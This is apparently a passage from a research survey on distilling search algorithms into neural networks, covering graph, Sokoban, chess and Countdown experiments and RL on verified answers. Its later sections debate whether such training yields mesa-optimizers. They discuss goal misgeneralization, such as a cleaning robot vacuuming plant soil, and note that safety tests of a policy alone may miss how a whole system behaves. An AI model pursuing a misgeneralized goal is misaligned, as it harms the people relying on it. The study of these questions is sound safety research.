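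The first step is usually the hardest, because the network must identify which branch contains the goal before it has produced any output. It works up the tree from the goal. The first layer links each node to its parent, and each of the other five layers can move up one level, so a single pass can cover five levels.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, storing the results at input positions it no longer needs, and its last layers join the pieces. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these positions, the network's choices didn't change for goals up to four steps away and hardly changed at five, but changed a lot beyond that. In difficult cases, the network also follows a rule of thumb, favoring nodes with further branches over dead ends.

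Climbing the tree from the goal is look-ahead in reverse. It requires no selection loop because each node has only one parent, so there is never a choice between routes.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used graphs in which several routes can lead to the same node. Their network also had six layers and had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. After training on 883 million carefully balanced examples, it was almost always right on graphs with up to 41 nodes.

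The transformer had learned to keep, for each node, a list of the other nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these lists. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer adds node 5 to the list for node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so five doublings are enough for a path of 32 steps, while a network that followed one step per layer would need 32 layers.

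This comes closer to a search, because the network works out where every available step leads and picks one that reaches the goal. But it extends all the lists at once, and what it finds doesn't affect what it examines next. The task is also easier than chess in one respect, because every node is already in the input, whereas a chess network has to construct the future positions itself.

The choice of training examples made a large difference. When Saparov and colleagues trained a network on simple random graphs, goals many steps away were extremely rare, and the network often failed at five steps even though it had seen such cases. A network trained on balanced examples with up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

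With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not consistently need less training. Written steps removed the need for depth, since three layers were enough to continue a written depth-first search (one that follows each route to its end before trying another) on every graph size tested, though learning to do so took more training as the graphs grew. The networks were tiny, with only 16 numbers per token in the main experiment, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would do better.

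*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out its steps, which confirms that written steps can replace network depth.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation for the sensitivity to training data. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes are connected if no shortest path in the graph is longer than 3^L steps, or 27 steps for three layers. The network learns the exact method when trained on graphs within this limit, but graphs beyond it lead the network to learn a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact method when Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond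 the limit from the training data. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that the graph's shape also matters, with nearly perfect results on grids but poor ones on graphs made of separate chains.

If the same holds in games, copying a very deep search could encourage a network to use rules of thumb even in positions where it could have looked ahead, because it is too shallow to work out some of the search's answers. This might help explain why Leela's network mixes rules of thumb with look-ahead, but none of these studies tested the idea on a game.

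### Answers alone or the whole search

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, compared the two kinds of training directly. Their teacher was A-star, a standard search algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the state n with the lowest value of

c(n) + h(n)

where c(n) is the number of steps taken so far and h(n) is an estimate of the number remaining. The researchers wrote every addition to the list and every exploration as a line of text. One group of transformers learned to write this record followed by the plan, and another group learned to write only the plan. The second group still had one pass for each token of the plan, so it wasn't limited to a single pass for the whole solution.

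The table shows their results on 200 new Sokoban puzzles.

| Training data | Parameters | Solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search and plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Plan only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search and plan | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

With only 200 puzzles, a difference of one or two points means little. The search records helped most with finding optimal plans, and without them a larger network made up much of the difference. The advantage was clearer in mazes. The plan-only models did much worse with 100,000 training examples or fewer, and their accuracy fell quickly as the mazes grew. The models that wrote out the search stayed accurate, but their outputs were 10 to 100 times as long.

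The difference was larger in Countdown, a number game that Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. The player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18, because 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A solution is easy to check but hard to find, because most first steps look equally plausible.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote out searches by 12 simple strategies on 500,000 problems, including the 43% of searches that failed. A model trained on these records solved 51.3% of new problems. An identical model trained on 500,000 correct solutions, without the searches, solved 25.7%. The records include the current numbers, the choice of what to try next and each return to an earlier point, but not the scores that guided the strategies. The model therefore carries out the selection loop in text but has to judge the options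 inside the network. It also has to do the arithmetic, and averaged about two mistakes per record.

But the searching model gets far more computation in this comparison, because it can write up to 4,096 tokens while the answer-only model stops after a few lines. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by letting the answer-only model try each problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, the answer-only model did better in Countdown and the searching model did better in Sudoku.

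In Countdown, the searching model copied its teacher's inefficiency along with its method. Most of the problems where it made many mistakes were ones where the teacher had too. The answer-only model usually needed fewer than ten attempts. The Sudoku puzzles started with only about 20 of 81 cells filled, so a solution requires many correct steps in a row, and starting over discards the correct steps already made.

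Making repeated attempts is also a form of search, because a loop outside the network checks each answer and selects among them. Qin and colleagues therefore compared two ways of searching, and their result doesn't show that a single answer can replace either one.

### Chess with search in the program or in the text

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested both ways of adding search to one model. Their 2.7-billion-parameter transformer learned from text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a chess variant with shuffled starting pieces. Given a position, it lists moves with an estimated winning chance for each, then names the best. It can also act as a world model by writing the position that follows a move. On randomly generated chess boards unlike any in real games, it got the next position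 right 99.6% of the time.

In the external search, ordinary code ran a Monte Carlo tree search and used the model for everything else, including the rules of the game. The table gives the estimated chess ratings.

| Player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without tree search | 2923 |
| 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
| 500 simulations | 3131 |
| 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level | 3474 |

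Searching with 2,000 simulations adds 286 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the model alone. The baseline already scores the available moves and compares them, so the gain comes from looking beyond the first move. Search also helped in the other games. It added about 400 points in Connect Four with 1,000 simulations, although the model without search used a slightly weaker way of choosing moves there.

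The ratings are only a rough guide to absolute strength. Schultz and colleagues tied them to chess engines' blitz ratings, but their own model is too slow to play blitz. On this scale, the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2926, but it was rated 2299 in their own tournament.

For the internal search, the researchers trained the model further on minimax search trees written out as text. The trees go up to three moves beyond the first list. After this training, the model writes such a tree, carries the values back to the start and outputs a move without outside code. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions.

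Playing strength rose with the size of the tree, although the largest tree tested had at most 20 future positions, from expanding four moves at each of two levels. In one example, the model initially ranked a move to d6 highest. After exploring its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

This is a learned selection loop that affects the choice, and researchers have looked for such a loop in Leela's network without finding one. But this loop runs through the text the model writes, so each comparison can use the results of earlier forward passes. The model's success at writing out a search is no evidence that it could carry out the same search in one forward pass.

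### Copying the best of many attempts

The simplest search for a language model is to generate several complete answers and keep the best. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, and they can distil it like any other search. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and a program can check each solution. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.9^16 = 0.81

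A student that copied this procedure perfectly would solve the problem on its first try 81% of the time, using a sixteenth of the computation and no checker.

The student's behaviour would not have to change very much. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best of n samples and the original model is at most

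log(n) − (n − 1)/n

For 16 samples this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. Many earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but the true divergence can be much smaller. If the checker only distinguishes right from wrong, the divergence in this example is

0.815 · log(0.815/0.1) + 0.185 · log(0.185/0.9) = 1.42

The divergence is small because selection makes good answers more common but cannot make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before. A solution that the model finds once in 10,000 attempts would appear in at most 0.16% of the perfect student's answers. The teacher would need about 17,000 samples to reach 81% on such a problem.

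A student may not be able to copy the teacher's procedure, because the teacher has a checker and the student doesn't. If a lock has ten equally likely codes, sixteen random guesses will open it 81% of the time. A student trained on the successful guesses will still open a new lock only 10% of the time with one guess, because nothing about the lock reveals its code. Distillation works when the problem contains clues to which attempts will succeed and the network can use those clues with the computation it has. A mathematics problem always determines its answer, but working it out may take more steps than the student can do.

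The 81% figure also requires every problem to have the same 10% success rate. If the model instead always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, 16 attempts solve no more problems than one attempt.

In many tasks, no program can check an answer exactly, so a second network has to judge it. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judges that score only the final result from judges that score every step. Either kind can be wrong, and a student trained on its choices will learn its errors, as a Go network can learn the errors of its value network.

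### Reinforcement learning on verified answers

Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. A common way to train them is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it, the model writes its reasoning and a final answer, then receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise.

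In one training method, the model generates many solutions to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The improved model then generates the next batch. This method is closely related to expert iteration. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the simplest form of expert iteration, sampling 96 solutions per question and training the original model on those that pass a filter. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) traces this family of methods to Anthony and colleagues' work on Hex.

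The connection is exact for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning. If π(y) is the probability of a solution y and r(y) is its reward, each update follows the average of

r(y) · ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the change to the network that makes y more likely. Wrong solutions have r(y) = 0 and drop out. What remains is the success rate multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(y) over the correct solutions, and that average is the update for imitating them.

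Methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also compare each solution with the others for the same problem, so they make the wrong ones less likely. This comparison seems to add little. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on correct solutions was competitive with GRPO, and that most of GRPO's advantage came from skipping problems on which every attempt failed.

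Unlike AlphaZero's network, which can answer at once, the language model still has to reason in steps when people use it, because it learns whole solutions, including the written reasoning. Training amortizes the choice among many attempts, but not the reasoning within an attempt. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) notes that large-scale training of this kind leads models to write longer chains of thought, which substantially improves their results on complex problems.

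The method also shares the main weakness of best-of-N sampling, which is that it can only reinforce solutions the model already finds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 98.4% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no correct solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems where new methods would help most therefore provide no training signal. The retrained Leela network had similar difficulty with moves it had rated unlikely. A tree search can do better because it also scores unfinished lines.

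Researchers disagree about how much this limits the trained models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how often at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 81% and 0%. The average success rate at the first attempt rises from 5.5% to 40.5%. But with 500 attempts, the original model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model solves only the first.

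*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that the original models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that this becomes more likely with hundreds of attempts. When the researchers also required the reasoning to be correct, training helped at every number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) still concludes that the usual method mostly preserves the range of solutions a model can find, but cites evidence of larger gains in areas the original model knows less well.

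Changes in training can move the limits found in these experiments. The curriculum study added outside structure to the training, which let the model make progress on problems it would otherwise never solve. Qin and colleagues found that the starting point matters too. During reinforcement learning, their model that wrote out its searches discovered better strategies. Their answer-only model got better at solving problems on the first attempt but worse when given many attempts.

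### Fewer written steps, or none

Since a single pass can do several steps of some calculations, a model may not have to write down every step. Qin and colleagues tested this in Countdown by removing one intermediate step from each written search. The model trained on the shortened searches did better than the one trained on full searches, and about as well as the answer-only model given repeated attempts. Writing out every step had apparently kept the network from doing work it could do internally.

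Lehnert and colleagues shortened the records further with a form of expert iteration. Their 45-million-parameter Sokoban model generated 32 solutions to each training puzzle, and the researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, provided it was shorter than the existing record. They then trained the model on the new records and repeated the process. After three rounds, its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than A-star's, and the share of puzzles it solved had risen from 92.5% to 95.5%. The model had learned to leave out unhelpful parts of the search, which is easier than doing the useful parts internally.

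Among the 45-million-parameter Sokoban models, those trained to write only the plan solved about two percentage points fewer puzzles than those trained to write the search as well, and their rate of optimal plans was about four points lower. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, the answer-only model solved half as many problems as the search-writing model. The loss in Sokoban may be small because a plan-only model still writes its plan one move at a time and can do some further planning before each move. In Countdown, the first operation often decides whether the problem is still solvable, and the model has to choose it before writing anything.

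The graph experiments suggest a limit to how many written steps a model can skip. Brinkmann and colleagues' network could climb five levels in one pass, so a written path could safely skip a few nodes at a time. Beyond that, the network had to work on several parts of the path in parallel or guess. The number of steps a model can leave out therefore depends on both the calculation and the number of layers. Steps that can run in parallel are easier to leave out than steps that each need the previous result.

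## Whether distillation makes learned optimizers less likely

Training has produced a selection loop in the Sokoban network and in language models that write out their searches as text. Nobody has found one in the single pass of a network that learned to copy a search. Researchers may have missed one, but there is also an argument that distillation makes such a loop less likely to form. If the argument is right, a network can learn to give many of a search's answers without becoming a mesa-optimizer.

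### The argument from incremental usefulness

The argument has four premises:

1. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, regardless of how the network computes them.
2. A network that copies a search can produce good outputs from many partial rules of thumb, and each rule helps a little even without the others.
3. An internal search helps only once a world model, an evaluator and a selection loop all work.
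4. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes that each improve the outputs.

If all four hold, training will keep adding and refining rules of thumb and may never assemble a search.

Improving one part of a search can add little benefit when the other parts work poorly. Suppose that a, b and c measure, from 0 to 1, how well the three parts of a search work, and that the benefit of the search is a · b · c. If each part is at 0.1, improving one of them to 0.2 adds only 0.001. If the other two are already at 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.081. A rule of thumb that adds 0.01 therefore helps ten times as much as the first improvement, but much less than the second.

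Hubinger and colleagues, who are generally more worried about learned optimizers, describe the same obstacle as a problem of reachability. Gradient descent needs a path along which results improve fairly steadily, but a search procedure may not improve results until much of it has formed. They also expect parts that depend on few others to develop first.

The first premise is true of ordinary training, but the choice of training examples can still favour one method over another. In the graph experiments, the same kind of network learned either an exact method or a rule of thumb, depending on which graphs it was trained on.

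Leela's raw network supports the second premise, since it plays at master level with a mixture of look-ahead and rules of thumb. But it is much weaker than the full program, so there is still a lot to gain in training from a better method. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar gap in mazes between models that write only the solution and models that write out their search, and this gap widens as the mazes grow.

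The third premise is the weakest. A world model and an evaluator can develop for reasons other than search. Leela, for example, has a value output because it is trained directly to produce one. In the Sokoban network, even part of the mechanism is useful, since extending a path by one square already helps on some levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that the weights that extend a path also carry back the signal that erases it after a dead end, so backtracking needed little new machinery. Competition between paths also appeared early in training.

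Gradient descent can therefore produce a simple selection loop, at least when a network learns from rewards to find paths on a grid. Leela's network, which has no known loop, fits the argument better, though its 15 layers may be too few to support one.

### Millidge's case for amortized systems

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argues that the difference between direct and amortized optimization matters for safety. A direct optimizer can use almost unlimited computation on a single decision, and with enough computation its behavior can differ arbitrarily from anything it has done before. An amortized system's performance in new situations depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and neural networks generalize unreliably far from their training data.

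Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to stay close to their past behaviour. More training computation mainly fits them more closely to the solutions in the data, with diminishing returns. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such book, so a better model would only write a better imitation of what people today might guess.

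If the training solutions contain almost no unsafe behaviour, better training should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. Developers would have to be careful about the dataset as well as the reward. They might also be able to predict the system's behaviour before releasing it, and sudden jumps in ability would be less likely.

The chess results partly support this. Ruoss and colleagues' small network lost about 500 rating points when the starting position changed, as one would expect of a system tied to its data. The Sokoban network's learned loop generalized further. The network was trained on 10×10 boards but solved a 40×40 level after researchers multiplied the weights that extend its paths by 1.4. It needed that adjustment, so even a learned loop doesn't automatically work far from its training data.

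Millidge's argument is harder to apply to expert iteration, because the dataset changes. In each round, search produces new moves for the next network to learn. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating every earlier version of AlphaGo this way. Each of its networks may have stayed close to its own data even as the data changed greatly between the first round and the last, so a guarantee about the first dataset would have meant little by the end.

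One commenter on Millidge's post objects that any behaviour can be described as fitting a distribution, so describing it that way doesn't make it harmless. Moving the problem into the data doesn't solve it either, because nobody has a dataset showing how a superintelligent system should behave, though such a dataset would be enough to train a safe imitator.

Millidge is uncertain about mesa-optimizers. The post suggests that the main constraint is architecture, because a pass of fixed length with no repetition or branching is poorly suited to powerful search. It warns that larger networks or new designs may change this, and that an optimizer could form across several passes, with each pass leaving information in the text for the next. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization.

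### When training might favour a search

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect learned search in some settings. The most important is a varied environment, which they describe with a simple model. A task has N situations, each requiring completely different behaviour. Training can supply a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options. The trained model supplies x bits of its own in each situation, and building a model that can do this uses up f(x) of the training effort. Training spreads the remainder over all the situations, so the total for each one is

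(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training finds the x that maximizes this total. Adding another bit of internal search is then worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training effort.

For example, let P be 2,000 and f(x) be 10x². The last column of the table adds a start-up requirement of 1,200 bits, which training has to meet before a search works at all. This requirement represents the obstacle in the argument from incremental usefulness.

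| Situations (N) | Bits without internal search | Bits with search, no start-up cost | Bits with search and start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100.5 | 40.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 15 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 14.1 | 8.9 |

The start-up overhead makes search the worse choice with 200 situations, but search is better with 1,000 despite that overhead. So enough variety can outweigh the overhead, provided that training can get through the period when its effort brings no gain, as the formula assumes it can.

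It also assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is far from true of chess. Chess positions vary almost endlessly, but many share forks, pins and weak kings, so one rule of thumb helps in a great many of them. The effective N is therefore much smaller than the number of positions. This may be why Leela's network plays so well without a known loop, contrary to Hubinger and colleagues' guess that a plain network would need something like a tree search to do so.

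A second condition is limited model size. Storing every turn of a long maze takes more space than storing a general procedure for finding paths, so pressure to keep a model compact could favour the procedure even if training contained only that one maze. Recent works repeat these arguments. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says planning may work better than memorizing when inputs vary widely, both in predicting the next word and in reinforcement learning. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents compactness, variety and the need for planning as three pressures that together make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. Neither tests the claim on distilled networks.

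*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, objects that a short program can still need a lot of computation. Its extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is sorted. The program is tiny, but a list of ten different items takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation and a great many parameters, so it can accommodate a long list of rules more easily than a long search. The post accepts that search may still have the advantage in randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Sokoban is fairly similar to those mazes because its layouts vary so much.

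John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replies in the comments that this argument treats search too much like trying every option. General methods can break a problem into smaller ones, reuse earlier results and find their own shortcuts, so they need far less computation. How much this helps a network with a few dozen layers is still unknown.

The third condition is how much computation the model can do when it is used. Hubinger and colleagues expect a limit on running time to discourage learned search, because training then favors working out useful rules in advance. Memory should encourage learned search by letting a model continue an unfinished calculation. The contrast between the Sokoban network and Leela fits this, although the two also differ in task and training.

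A model with room for more computation won't necessarily use it to search. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to reason about chess in "silent thoughts", internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself instead of writing words. In principle, such a vector can hold several candidate moves at once. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. But replacing the thoughts with random noise or one fixed vector made no measurable difference, so the improvement came mostly from changes to the weights. The model was a weak player, and its choice of moves did not improve. A stronger player might use its thoughts differently.

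Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building a search into a system by hand reduces the need for a learned one. This applies only partly to AlphaZero, because its training compares the result of the search with the raw policy, before any search improves it. A learned search inside the network would still lower the training loss if it brought the policy closer to that result.

### Can a single pass contain a search?

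*Clarifying mesa optimization* compares current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster relies on rules of thumb learned from years of slower calculation instead of repeating it. According to the post, a network that cannot repeat a search step would need a separate copy of it in each layer, which seems a wasteful use of weights.

Commenters dispute this. A network can store many functions in the same weights, so it may have room for the copies. One commenter points to experiments in which a 12-layer transformer received examples of an unfamiliar function and predicted more of its values about as well as a small network trained on those examples for 5,000 steps. This suggests the transformer runs some kind of optimization in a single pass, although another participant considers the evidence inconclusive.

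Comparing options is certainly possible in one pass. A network can compute the larger of two scores as

max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

and *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* builds a selector from small subnetworks in this spirit. Comparing scores in pairs, five rounds are enough to find the best of 32. The difficulty is in producing the scores, and in using one comparison to decide what to examine next.

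Larger models may do more look-ahead within a single forward pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found internal features for words that a language model was going to write later, and changing those features affected what it wrote. Smaller models rarely had such features. This is evidence that the model does simple look-ahead in one pass, but not that it chooses between competing plans.

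Some of the disagreement is about when a network counts as an optimizer. *Beren's deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, a later summary of Millidge's post, treats direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum. *Clarifying mesa optimization* likewise predicts that the ability to plan will increase gradually, with no clear point at which a network becomes an optimizer. The chess and Sokoban networks support this view, since each has some parts of a search, to different degrees. A gradual increase would give researchers more time to study the problem but no clear warning sign.

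Another objection is that a good enough imitation of an optimizer must itself be an optimizer. One reply to Millidge says that language models imitate people pursuing goals quite well, and Hubinger and colleagues note that predicting human behaviour may require something like human judgement and motives. But a network can also reproduce goal-directed behaviour through learned responses, without optimizing. Leela's network has no known search loop, yet it matches its teacher's preferences in many positions. The forgotten puzzles show where such an imitation fails.

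Rules of thumb can't reproduce the results of every search. In the forum discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, a commenter proposed a game in which players add letters to a string and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. The winner depends on one bit of the final result. The game has no useful patterns, so a player has to calculate. But each scramble takes many sequential steps, so a network with few layers would probably fail to learn the game. The tasks that most require search can also be the hardest to search in a single forward pass.

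### Whether a policy without a loop is safer

A distilled policy can carry over its teacher's aims without representing them as goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that tries to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it discovers it can collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. If the robot plans by search, it may discover this the first time it sees a plant. A policy distilled from its behaviour in homes without plants has no example to copy, and might leave the soil alone. But if the training homes had plants, the policy would learn to vacuum the soil as readily as the floor.

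The lack of a search loop therefore gives some protection against a network inventing new ways to reach a bad goal, but little against it using ways its teacher has already found. *AI Deception* (2025) describes the wider problem as goal misgeneralization, in which a model's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not. This can happen in a model that has not been shown to search internally. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* raises the same possibility for AlphaZero's policy network. Its writer expects that the network does not search, but it might still fail in ways similar to a search process because it learned to imitate one.

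Even a harmless policy can become part of a searching system. One commenter replying to Millidge expects people to build optimizers around networks, like AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop to plan and carry out tasks. Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, compares the difference between AlphaGo's policy and its tree search to that between stored knowledge and flexible reasoning. Language models of early 2025 already had strong stored knowledge, and written chains of thought and surrounding programs were quickly improving their flexible reasoning.

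The shelf-packing robot optimizes as a whole system even though its policy does little optimizing itself. The policy only proposes feasible actions, and a value function ranks them. When Saha and colleagues trained the policy only on actions from successful plans, which would have made it more selective, the system did worse in the next round of search. A safety test of the policy alone would therefore provide little information about what the complete robot will do.

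External search has one advantage over learned search in that programmers know where it is. They can limit how long it runs and specify or directly train its objective. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if the objective is a neural network, training still doesn't determine how it will score situations unlike those in its training data.
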